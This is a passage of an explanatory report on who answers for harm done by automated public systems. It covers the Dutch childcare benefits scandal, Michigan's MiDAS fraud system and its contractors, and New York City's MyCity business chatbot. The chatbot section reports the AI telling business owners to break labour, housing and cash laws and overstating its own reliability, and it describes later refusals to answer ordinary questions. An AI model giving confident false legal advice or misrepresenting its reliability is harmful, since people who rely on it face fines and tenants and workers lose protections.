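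The model made the harm fall unequally, but most of the financial damage came from the recovery rule and the officials who applied it. Without the model, the office would have spread its checks differently and probably checked foreign parents less often, but a parent with €200 missing would still have owed €10,000. Under a proportionate recovery rule, most checks would have ended in a small correction, though the model would still have discriminated. The Eindhoven families would have lost their benefits with or without a model, because officials acted on a suspicion about the agency.

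Discrimination also went well beyond one data field. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives opinions on discrimination complaints, had decided 31 parents' cases by the end of 2025. It found indirect discrimination on grounds of race in 27, direct discrimination in one and none in three, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

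### The resignation, the prosecutors and the courts

Parents, their lawyers, two journalists and a few persistent MPs had exposed the affair by 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

The resignation acknowledged the injustice and was accountability in Bovens's sense, but it did not much change who was in power. An election was due in two months anyway. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, his party won, and he formed another government a year after resigning.

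A week earlier, prosecutors had declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The finance ministry had itself reported the authority for possible discrimination and for extortion by officials, the offence of demanding money that an official knows is not owed. The prosecutors said they could not prosecute the tax authority because it was part of the state, which Dutch law does not allow them to prosecute. They also found no grounds to suspect individual officials of either offence.

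This immunity goes back to a 1994 Supreme Court judgment about a fuel leak at the Volkel air base. The court reasoned that the state acts in the public interest and that ministers answer to parliament for what it does. Another argument is that a criminal fine on the state would only move public money around. Local authorities are immune only when they carry out tasks that the law reserves for government.

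This immunity removes one answer to the problem of many hands, which is to charge the organisation when no individual is guilty of a crime. Prosecutors could charge neither the tax authority nor its officials, and left the matter to politics. The lower house of parliament had voted to abolish the immunity, but the Senate rejected the bill in 2015.

In October 2021, a group of district court judges concluded that the courts had failed to protect parents and had followed the Council of State for too long. The next month, the Council's judges published their own review, apologised, and accepted that they could have dropped the all-or-nothing rule earlier. Courts rarely criticise themselves in this way, and it mattered because the rulings had given officials legal cover. The reviews were limited, however, because the judges were examining themselves and no outside body could impose a consequence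 on them.

A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It examined decades of anti-fraud policy and found that government, parliament and the courts had all failed. It warned that the same thing could happen again because the underlying patterns had not changed.

### What a fine on the state achieves

Only the Dutch Data Protection Authority punished the tax authority as an organisation. In December 2021 it imposed a €2.75 million fine for the unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The tax authority had kept records of dual nationality that it did not need, and had used nationality both in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud.

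In April 2022, the regulator then fined the tax authority €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening*. The list held records on more than 270,000 people and covered far more than childcare benefit. The regulator found that the tax authority had no legal basis for the list, kept entries too long and secured them poorly, and that many entries were wrong or out of date.

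These fines can seem merely symbolic. The money went from a ministry to the treasury, so the state as a whole lost nothing. No official paid, and parents received none of the money. The fines totalled €6.45 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the expected cost of compensation. The tax authority had also stopped using the model's nationality feature and closed the blacklist before either fine was imposed.

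The decisions still established that a public body had broken the law, which the prosecutors' refusal had left unsettled, and the ministry could have challenged them in court. The minister then had to explain the finding to parliament, and the fine still came out of a budget that somebody had to manage. A regulator that fined companies for such conduct but not the government would also struggle to justify the difference. But the finding mattered more than the fine, and publishing the decision without a fine would have achieved much of the same.

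The compensation operation has since been an unplanned test of whether financial penalties change a public body's behaviour. If the office misses a legal deadline, a parent can claim a penalty payment, which goes to the parent rather than the treasury. By the end of 2025 the office had paid more than €59 million in these penalties, about nine times the two fines together. Courts had also ordered it 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed that date 14,083 times, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the lower house.

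In June 2026, the Council of State concluded that the penalty payments no longer worked as an incentive. The state secretary agreed and admitted that the system had not complied with the law. Fines may still work on public bodies that are able to comply. An agency can obey an order to delete a blacklist within days, but no penalty will make it decide thousands of cases on time if it lacks the staff.

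### The flat payment and the full assessment

In December 2020, the cabinet promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, however small the original debt. A parent's claim can pass through three stages:

1. The compensation office makes a quick first check. If it recognises the parent as a victim, it pays €30,000.
2. A caseworker goes through each benefit year, hears the parent's own account and calculates what the state owes. If the result is higher than €30,000, the parent receives the difference.
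3. A parent whose losses are greater still can claim for additional damage, such as a lost job or home.

Under the second-stage formula, the office corrects the benefit itself and adds compensation for financial harm, at 25 per cent of the amount the parent lost, and for distress, at €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. If the office wrongly reclaimed €12,000 and the problems lasted eight years, the parent would get back the €12,000, plus €3,000 for financial harm and €8,000 for distress. That makes €23,000 before interest, so the minimum would raise the payment to €30,000. The half-years are counted until the office decides the case, so its own delays increase the amount for distress.

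By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the office had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. It had finished almost all the full assessments, and awarded an average of about €40,400:

| Award after the full assessment | Parents |
|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

The quick check was faster but less accurate than the full assessment, which recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick check had missed, about a third of all recognised victims.

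Children also receive up to €10,000, depending on their age, and the office had paid 115,368 of them by the end of 2025. Former partners can receive €10,000. The government has cancelled about €1.06 billion that families owed to public bodies and paid off almost €216 million of their arrears to private creditors, so that families would not have to spend their compensation on old debts.

### The assessment of actual damage

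Compensation for additional damage has been the slowest part of the repair. At first, parents took these claims to an expert committee, the *Commissie Werkelijke Schade*, which examined what each person had actually lost. The committee gave about 550 opinions in 2025. The ministry calculated that the remaining claims would take another ten to twenty years at that pace.

On the advice of a committee led by Chris van Dam, the government has moved most claims to two simpler routes that use the same table of fixed amounts. Parents can tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out the damage with them, or they can enter their losses themselves on MijnHerstel, a government website. Both routes are meant to end in a signed settlement.

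The government had hoped that most people would choose the website, which can produce an offer within a month. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four out of five chose SGH, where it takes three times as long. They may well prefer to talk to someone outside the state, because the state once ruined them through its forms.

The foundation SGH cannot keep up with its claims. The 2025 budget allowed for 14,000 settlements through SGH, but the foundation completed just over 1,300. By September 2026 it was closing about 300 claims a month but needed to close at least 675. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH took up their claim.

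In the summer of 2026, the ministry opened a third route for losses that do not fit a table of fixed amounts, such as the loss of a business or a high income. The loss is calculated individually, and the parent must show how large it was and that the benefit problems caused it. The office gives parents much more benefit of the doubt under the fixed amounts.

### Why admitting fault did not make it quick

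The state admitted that it had wronged parents as a group, but it still had to establish which parents, in which years, and what each had lost. The repair operation has handled about 200,000 people, counting applicants, children and former partners. A Robodebt debt can be recalculated from pay records, whereas a Dutch caseworker has to reconstruct what an official did a decade ago and why.

One obstacle is the parents' files, which run from a few dozen pages to more than a thousand. Staff must black out other people's details before handing them over. In a March 2026 debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026), the MP Jimmy Dijk recalled that in November 2019 a state secretary had promised parents their files within a month. The average wait for a file was still 91 days in 2025, but it fell to 45 days in early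 2026.

It is even harder to establish what the scandal caused. A marriage may have broken down because of the debt, for other reasons, or because the debt made an existing problem worse. More than 2,000 children from affected families went into care, and many parents blame the scandal. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely, but such a comparison cannot show what happened in one household. The government had promised to review all these children's files. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported families' anger in September when it appeared that this would not happen. Two weeks later the cabinet announced that it would begin with a limited number of files and apologise to the children in January 2027.

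Parents can also challenge every decision. By the end of 2025 the office had received 19,903 objections and had yet to resolve 8,703 of them. Parents are right to insist on these safeguards, since they were harmed by the lack of a fair hearing. But each objection takes up lawyers' and caseworkers' time, and a court deadline for one parent doesn't help the others who are waiting.

Generous compensation can also cause problems. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, citing internal messages and seven people close to the assessments. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that these errors had delayed help for real victims, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings about the problem.

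The dispute is about old letters. If the office could not show that it had written to a parent before stopping her benefit, it could treat this as a sign of bias. The ministry does have a database of the letters it sent, which government auditors have found reliable. But Palmen called the NRC report incorrect and incomplete, because the database shows only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. To find out how many payments were mistaken, the office would have to assess every parent again, and Palmen refuses to do that to people who have been promised certainty. Her refusal is reasonable at this stage, though it means nobody will know the number.

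The alternatives also had drawbacks. A single flat payment with no further claims would have been much faster, but it would have left the worst-hit families with a fraction of what they lost. Assessing every family individually would have been fairer in theory, but some victims could have died before it was finished. The Netherlands offered the flat payment first and individual assessment afterwards, so it bore the expense of the flat payments and still faced the delays of individual assessment.

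In March 2026, the ministry expected the whole operation to cost €11.6 billion. Of the €6.9 billion spent by the end of 2025, only about €1.7 billion was compensation from the flat payment and the full assessments. The rest includes debt relief, payments to relatives, help from municipalities and the cost of an office with almost 1,900 full-time posts. The government still wants to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), it is likely to miss that date, and Palmen told MPs in October that another year would cost about €200 million.

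## Michigan's unemployment fraud system: suing the state, its officials and its contractors

The Australian and Dutch governments designed their own systems, so the people they harmed could pursue only the state, but Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency brought in private firms. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for its fraud investigations. MiDAS could issue fraud accusations, impose penalties and collect the money without an employee examining the case. Claimants who denied fraud sued the state, its officials and the firms. The state paid US$20 million, two senior officials won immunity, and the firms settled with four people for $180,000.

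### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

In a dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, Judge Alice Batchelder describes how a typical case proceeded:

1. A former employer objected to the person's claim, or MiDAS found a mismatch between benefits and earnings after spreading a quarter's earnings evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt had spread a year's over fortnights.
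2. MiDAS sent a questionnaire by post, or put it in the person's online account and sent a general email asking them to check the account.
3. If the person did not reply in time, usually within 10 days, or chose certain answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud.
4. MiDAS sent notices demanding repayment, a penalty of up to four times the benefit, and interest at 1 per cent a month. The person had 30 days to appeal.
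5. If the person neither appealed nor paid, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Batchelder calculates that a woman whom MiDAS accused of fraud four years after she received $400 in benefits would owe $3,232: the $400, a penalty of $1,600 and interest of $1,232.

The questionnaire did not mention fraud. Its first question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and the software ignored the answer "no". The second asked why the person believed they were entitled to benefits, and none of the eight answers offered was that they had qualified.

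| Reply to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed the claim or reported for the person | Fraud |
| The person misunderstood the rules, reported pay after deductions, had not yet received the pay, or thought the employer had reported it | Honest mistake, but the person must repay |
| "Other" | The case leaves the automatic process |
| No reply | Fraud |

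The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud determinations were made because people had not replied. Failure to reply was weak evidence of fraud, because MiDAS checked claims up to six years old and many of the people it contacted had stopped claiming long before. Some had moved house, and others no longer looked at their accounts. Thousands of letters came back undeliverable, and the agency did not follow them up. The notices gave a phone number, but state auditors found that staff left more than 90 per cent of the calls unanswered.

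Patti Jo Cahoo, whose name is on the main federal lawsuit, received benefits in the first half of 2013. Her former employer said she had left voluntarily. In May 2014, an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS put a questionnaire in her online account. She was no longer claiming benefits and had been deleting the agency's emails. A year later, the agency found she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She discovered the full amount on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. The agency reversed the finding in 2017.

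### How many findings were wrong

Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93 per cent. According to Batchelder, this is the share of 22,427 reviewed automatic fraud findings that turned out to involve no fraud. That would be about 20,900 false accusations. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), an earlier ruling in the same case, the Sixth Circuit attributes the review to Michigan's Auditor General.

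The percentage applies only to the automatic findings in that review, and Batchelder notes that it has since been questioned. According to the state's own evidence, MiDAS played some part in 67,740 fraud findings. The claimants argued that at least half of those were wrong. That rate is lower than the review's, but it would mean a larger number of errors, involving more than 33,000 people or cases.

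A person found not to have committed fraud could still owe money. Kristen Mendyk, another claimant, conceded that she had reported the wrong earnings but said it was a mistake. An honest mistake would have left her owing $9,355 in overpaid benefits, but not the $22,702 penalty. She later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency, which reduced what she had to pay to $6,793.70.

The problems became public in 2015. In April, claimants and their supporters sued agency officials in Zynda v Arwood. The Auditor General published a critical report in June, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August. In November, the Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices had violated federal law. The parties settled Zynda in early 2017 (WKAR, *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases*, 2017). The state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings.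 Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based only on mismatches identified by a computer. Two other lawsuits sought compensation.

### Who designed what

In December 2020, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the evidence about the contractors in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*. CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consultancy, joined the project around February 2010. It studied how Michigan and other states looked for fraud, helped write the request for bids on the software contract, and then managed the project. FAST Enterprises, a software company, won that contract in August 2011. It adapted its existing GenTax product, configured almost every part of MiDAS, and trained the agency's staff.

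The third firm was SAS Institute, an analytics software company. Lawson's ruling contains almost nothing about its work, and it was no longer a defendant by then.

The agency supplied the "logic trees", the rules that determined when a case counted as fraud. Responsibility for the features that did the most harm was more mixed:

| Feature | Agency | CSG | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading income over a quarter | Adopted it | Recommended it when neither employer nor claimant gave usable figures | Configured the software |
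| Finding fraud when nobody replied | Set the rule | Helped write the bidding document, which asked for automatic decisions in such cases | Coded the rule |
| Vague questionnaire | Drafted and approved it | Advised clearer wording, which the agency ignored | Built the template; witnesses disagreed about whether it helped with the wording |
| No human review | Chose to do without it | Advised that examiners review decisions, but helped write a bidding document that asked for none | Built the automatic process |

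CSG's advice on the questionnaire would have helped claimants. CSG recommended a title that made clear the inquiry concerned fraud, and a statement of how much money was at stake. But it also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences, including a penalty set by state law, seemed too harsh.

### Making the state pay for a constitutional wrong

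In December 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He followed the instructions in its notices and protested on time through its website, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015, it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and he sued that month on behalf of himself and others in his position. The agency later returned his money.

The first dispute was over when the six-month period for claimants to act began. The agency argued that the period began when it issued its findings, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that it began when the agency first took a person's property. Under that rule, Bauserman and another claimant, Teddy Broe, had acted in time, but a third, Karl Williams, had not.

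The second dispute was whether the state had to pay damages at all. Michigan's constitution forbids the state to take property without due process, which normally means fair notice and a chance to be heard. But it does not say that a victim can claim money, and no statute offered compensation for this kind of wrong. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the judges decided by four votes to three that courts can award damages when the state violates the state constitution, with two exceptions:

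- The constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right.
- Another branch has already provided an adequate remedy, meaning one that protects the right at least as well as a court claim would.

Neither applied. The benefits statute let people appeal decisions about their benefits, but Bauserman was complaining about how the agency had used MiDAS to take property. Justice Megan Cavanagh reasoned that a right nobody can enforce is only a wish, and that courts exist to enforce constitutional rights. The majority also held that the state must answer for its agents whether or not they were following an official policy, so claimants don't have to work out which of the many people involved was responsible.

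Justice David Viviano objected that only the legislature may create a right to sue for money. He also complained that the second exception gave legislators little guidance, since they could satisfy it only by guessing what remedy the court would have chosen. His objections have some force, but the legislature had not provided a remedy, so under his approach Bauserman could have obtained an order to stop the practice but no compensation for the harm it had already done. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) notes that the US Supreme Court, by contrast, had all but stopped allowing similar claims for money under the federal constitution shortly before Michigan's ruling.

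The Michigan judges had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, so their ruling did not establish that the agency was liable. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement in October, less than three months after the ruling. A judge approved it in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people would share the money, an average of less than $6,700 each.

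At the hearing, the judge congratulated the lawyers on a "100 percent settlement or better" for the people they could represent, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). He added that the Supreme Court had limited whom they could represent, presumably referring to the six-month rule. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) had estimated that the ruling would allow about 40,000 workers to sue, but fewer than a tenth of that number shared the settlement.

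### Why the officials never faced a jury

In March 2017, Cahoo and several others sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people claim damages from those who violate their constitutional rights while using state authority. States are not liable for damages under this law, so claimants must sue individuals, firms or local governments.

Officials in these cases can plead qualified immunity, which shields them from liability unless they violated a right that was already "clearly established", usually by an earlier court decision on similar facts. In 2019, the appeals court denied immunity on the due process claim. The claimants alleged that MiDAS had cut off people's benefits as soon as it found fraud, and the US Supreme Court had held in 1970 that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments.

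By 2023, only four claimants remained in the case. Judge Lawson had refused to let it proceed as a class action, partly because he would have had to establish whether each person had received a notice. None of the four had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had taken their money months or years after issuing notices that explained how to appeal.

Two supervisors were still defendants: Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, and Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy unit. The Sixth Circuit granted both immunity by two votes to one, because they could not have known from earlier cases that these forms and procedures were unlawful.

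The majority thought it made no sense to let a computer program like MiDAS decide whether somebody had intended to deceive. But the claimants had not linked the two supervisors to many of the worst faults, such as the undelivered letters and unanswered phones, and Section 1983 does not make managers liable for everything their staff do. Geskey had also advised against the fraud rules. Batchelder would have let a jury decide. In her view, people lost their rights when the agency issued its finding, and the two supervisors appeared to be using their own incompetence as an excuse.

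The ruling depended on when the harm happened, as the first Bauserman dispute had. Treating the seizure of money as the harm had given Bauserman more time to sue, but it hurt Cahoo because it meant the notices came before the harm and counted as a warning.

In response to the worry that new technology would let officials escape liability, the majority said it would have reached the same result if employees had done everything by hand. That is probably true. But the majority chose not to decide whether the questionnaires were unconstitutional, so an official who used similar forms in future could still say that the appeals court had never ruled such forms unconstitutional.

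### What the contractors argued

Section 1983 covers a private firm only if it acts for the state, and a government contract alone does not establish that. Courts also look for factors such as the firm's use of a power that traditionally belongs only to government, state pressure on the firm to act as it did, or close joint action with officials. FAST and CSG argued that they were not state actors, but Lawson rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* by referring back to his earlier ruling. Joint action fits the facts best, since he had found that both firms worked "hand-in-hand" with the agency.

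A firm that counts as a state actor can end up with less protection than an official, because it cannot claim qualified immunity. It can argue that it acted in good faith, but Lawson held that this defence protects people who relied on a law that courts later overturned. Michigan law had required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software was not a representative. When FAST also argued that MiDAS was not a "person" whom anyone could sue, Lawson quoted the line "MiDAS did not create itself" from the appeals court's 2019 answer to that kind of argument.

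The firms also argued that the agency had caused any harm. This argument mattered at two stages, starting with standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. To have standing, a claimant must show an injury that is "fairly traceable" to the defendant. Lawson easily found the injury traceable to FAST, which had built the system. CSG was a closer call, because giving advice that someone else freely chooses to follow is not enough. But CSG had also managed the project and monitored the system's performance.

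To win damages, the claimants would also have had to prove that the harm was foreseeable and would not have happened without the firm's conduct. Lawson thought a jury could find both. The agency had hired CSG for its expertise, so it would naturally follow CSG's recommendations. He found FAST's argument more persuasive than CSG's, since FAST may have had very little control over the agency's policies. Even so, FAST's staff had attended the development meetings, and the firm had promised that the system would comply with the law.

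These rulings allowed the case to continue but did not establish that either firm was liable. Three of the claimants had filed for bankruptcy without listing the lawsuit as an asset, so the firms argued that those claims belonged to the creditors. Lawson told Cahoo that he would dismiss her claim unless the bankruptcy trustee assigned it to her before trial.

The case against the firms ended in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The four claimants accepted $180,000, an average of $45,000 each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That was less than 1 per cent of what the state paid. Lawyers for both firms said they would have won at trial, and FAST's lawyers added that the claimants had conceded that FAST was not responsible for the harm. Because the case settled, no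 jury decided whether the firms were to blame. Lawson's rulings are those of a trial judge and do not bind other courts.

### Should building to specification be a defence?

FAST's position has some merit. The agency alone controlled the logic trees, and knowing Michigan law was its job. If FAST had refused to code rules it disliked, or had quietly softened them, a private company would have been making benefits policy, which is what Loi and Spielkamp object to in benign technocracy. A supplier that had to insure itself against every decision its client made would also charge more or stop bidding for government work.

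But FAST had agreed to write the code, develop the templates for the questionnaires and notices, and make sure that they met legal requirements for delivery. An agency that has paid for such a promise is likely to check less carefully itself. The most serious fault was also visible in the rules. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to assess. It inferred fraud from silence and disregarded written denials. The programmers did not need a lawyer to notice this, and they were better placed than any claimant to raise it.

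Lawson quickly rejected the defence, comparing it to the plea of just following orders. The comparison is fair to a supplier that had good reason to ask questions and did not, but too harsh on one that cannot tell that an instruction is unlawful.

CSG can hardly rely on the defence, because it helped to write the specification. It recommended income spreading, and Khadija Cole, another of the claimants, had evidence that income spreading was why MiDAS flagged her. The agency's records showed her earning exactly $733.45 every week for three months. However, CSG had also advised the agency to make the questionnaire clearer and have examiners review the decisions. If a firm gives a clear written warning and the client overrules it, the client should be responsible for the consequences.

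A sensible rule would therefore treat each feature separately, in line with Reed and colleagues' view that responsibility should depend on contribution, knowledge and control. CSG would answer for income spreading, and FAST for whatever it had promised to check. The agency would remain liable to claimants for every feature. To pursue a firm as well, claimants would need access to the contracts and advice, which in this case emerged only through years of litigation.

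Michigan's next large class action over unemployment benefits was also against the agency. During the pandemic, the agency overpaid many claimants and then tried to recover the money, sometimes while their appeals were pending. The State of Michigan's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) explains that people could claim back what they had repaid too early. FOX 2 Detroit's *Approval of $55M Michigan class-action lawsuit involving unemployment payments delayed a month* puts the settlement at $55 million, with a final hearing due in April 2025. Bauserman had made much the same complaint ten years earlier, when the agency took his tax refund before resolving his protest.

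## New York City's business chatbot: wrong official advice and who bears the cost

Michigan's software issued decisions that people could at least appeal, whereas New York City's MyCity chatbot only gave advice. Business owners who followed a wrong answer would themselves be breaking the law, and the city could fine them for it. Nobody has established whether any owner followed one, so what an owner could recover has to be worked out mainly from older cases about mistakes by human officials. Those cases suggest that recovery is unlikely.

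### What the city promised

Mayor Eric Adams launched the chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, a portal meant to bring the city's services together. It ran on Microsoft's cloud, used OpenAI's models and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages for businesses. In its press release, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use In NYC* (2023), the NYC Mayor's Office offered business owners "actionable and trusted information" on matters such as avoiding violations and fines.

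Adams told reporters that an AI system that searched the whole internet would pick up misinformation, so the city would limit its chatbot to pages it knew to be accurate. He promised "accurate and correct information", according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the launch. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, said owners would never again have to go from page to page looking for what they needed.

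But a model limited to certain sources can still give answers those sources don't support. Wilkins, in *Mamdani Shuts Down NYC's Disastrous AI Chatbot*, quotes the chatbot's reply to a question about whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips. The chatbot accurately described the rules on reporting tips, then concluded, with no support from those rules, that the employer was "therefore" allowed to take a portion.

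### What the chatbot got wrong

In March 2024, The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, published its tests of the chatbot with the local newsroom THE CITY. Their report, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*, compared its answers with the law:

| Question | Chatbot's answer | The law | Who loses if the owner follows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
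| Must landlords accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or their family lives | Tenants |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a 2020 city law | Customers without bank accounts |
| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage | Workers |

The chatbot's answers were also inconsistent. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of The Markup's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong one. An owner who later had to prove what the chatbot had advised could not rely on asking it again. The city stated on its page that it would delete most data within 30 days, so an owner without a screenshot might have no evidence.

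The city did not discover these errors through complaints. More than 19,000 people had queried the chatbot by September 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* records that the small business department received only 16 questions or complaints about the entire business site that year. People rarely complain about an answer they have no reason to doubt, and an owner might learn that it was wrong only when an inspector arrived.

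### A stronger warning

Adams kept the chatbot online and said the city would fix it. The page originally carried a small note about possible errors. The city now called the chatbot "a beta product" and told visitors to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But the chatbot answered yes when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior*.

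Reporters kept finding serious errors. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) describes an answer suggesting that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

The warning was sensible, but it undercut the reason for having the chatbot, because an owner who checks every answer against the city's web pages still has to go from page to page. It helped the city's legal position more than it helped owners, since anyone who ignored it would find it harder to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

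The city also adjusted the chatbot's instructions and settings in April 2024, then moved it to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in May and GPT-4o in June. These changes improved some answers, though the city appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer.

### What the companies promised

New York built the service itself on a model bought from an outside supplier, as the British government did with GOV.UK Chat. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation handled the purchasing and led the development. The small business department managed the content and worked with Nuvalence, a software firm, on the chatbot.

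The companies promised much less in public than the mayor did. Microsoft declined to comment on The Markup's first report. In April 2024, a spokesperson told Offenhartz that the company was working with city employees to make the answers accurate and keep them grounded in official documents, but offered users no guarantee. Rakesh Malhotra, Nuvalence's co-founder, had told a panel in March that people should "expect some bumps".

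An owner would have difficulty suing any of these firms. New York courts generally allow a claim for careless misinformation only if the two sides had a relationship close to a contract. Someone typing a question into a free city website has no such relationship with Microsoft, OpenAI or Nuvalence. If a company had given the city a warranty, the city could enforce it, but the owner probably could not.

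### The Comptroller's audit

On 30 December 2025, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander, the city's elected auditor, published the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025). It covered the whole portal, on which the city had spent more than $100 million through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. The chatbot accounted for very little of this spending. Its foundations cost nearly $600,000 to build, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses to break the law* (2026).

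The auditors tested the chatbot with ordinary questions about city services, and with questions that journalists had already shown it got wrong. When they asked twice where a restaurant could leave its trash, the chatbot first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. A question about summer camps worked only after they changed the word order, and even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English.

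Many of the failures in the audit were refusals to answer, whereas in 2024 the press had found false answers stated confidently. The change was probably an improvement for business owners, because a refusal wastes their time but does not get them fined. The chatbot was still unreliable on basic matters, and failed to answer a question about who the mayor was.

The technology office and the auditors drew very different conclusions from the same records:

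| Measure | Technology office | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 95 to 99 per cent | 84.8 to 92.7 per cent in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25 per cent of all responses | 71 per cent of the users who rated an answer |

The office and the auditors got different accuracy rates because the office divided by the number of prompts its system had recorded, while the auditors divided by the number of questions people had asked. The office also left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement".

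Neither feedback figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The office's percentage treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The auditors' figure comes from a small group, who may have been more likely to rate answers that annoyed them. The accuracy rates are more useful, and even at the auditors' highest accuracy rate, about one question in 14 did not get an accurate answer.

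The findings on contracts concerned the wider portal. The city had paid the consultancy Innovative Business Concepts $2.5 million for early planning work. The auditors asked for the roadmap, detailed project plans and cost estimates that the contracts required, and concluded that the office had no evidence of receiving them. In its written response to the Comptroller, the office argued that it had handed over hundreds of pages of documents, that the firm's role in 2022 was only to provide a starting point, and that later consultants wrote more detailed plans. It also accused the auditors of judging a flexible software project by the standards of a rigid one.

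The office was right that software plans change, but a flexible method still leaves a record of what the client agreed to drop. The auditors found that the office had formally amended two of the contracts to add work but had never asked to remove any. A public body that cannot show what a supplier owed it will struggle to recover money from it when something goes wrong. The purchasing methods also made outside scrutiny harder. *How Eric Adams's MyCity Portal Became a $100 Million Question Mark* (Groz, 2025) had found that the city placed much of the work through standing agreements, and that the firms it chose then brought in others whose work the city's regulators did not oversee.

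The office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations, including one to test the chatbot systematically for wrong and inconsistent answers. It said it already did this, but its evidence included only a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The New York City Comptroller's *MyCity Portal Development and Implementation* (2025), a summary of the audit, records that the office chose to make no changes.

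### How the chatbot closed

By then Adams was about to leave office. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" on 28 January 2026 (date from Vice, 2026) and said cutting it could save money as the city faced a $12 billion budget gap. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the press investigation and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot offline by 4 February, nearly two years after journalists first exposed its errors.

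The notice left on the page said that the "beta test has ended" and sent visitors to the city's main website, but it did not warn earlier users that they might have received wrong advice. The election and the budget gave the new mayor reasons to close the chatbot, but neither helped business owners who had already acted on its answers.

### Could a fined owner hold the city to its answer?

Suppose a café owner asks the chatbot whether she can refuse cash. It answers yes, so she takes a screenshot of the answer and puts up a card-only sign. An inspector then fines her $1,000.

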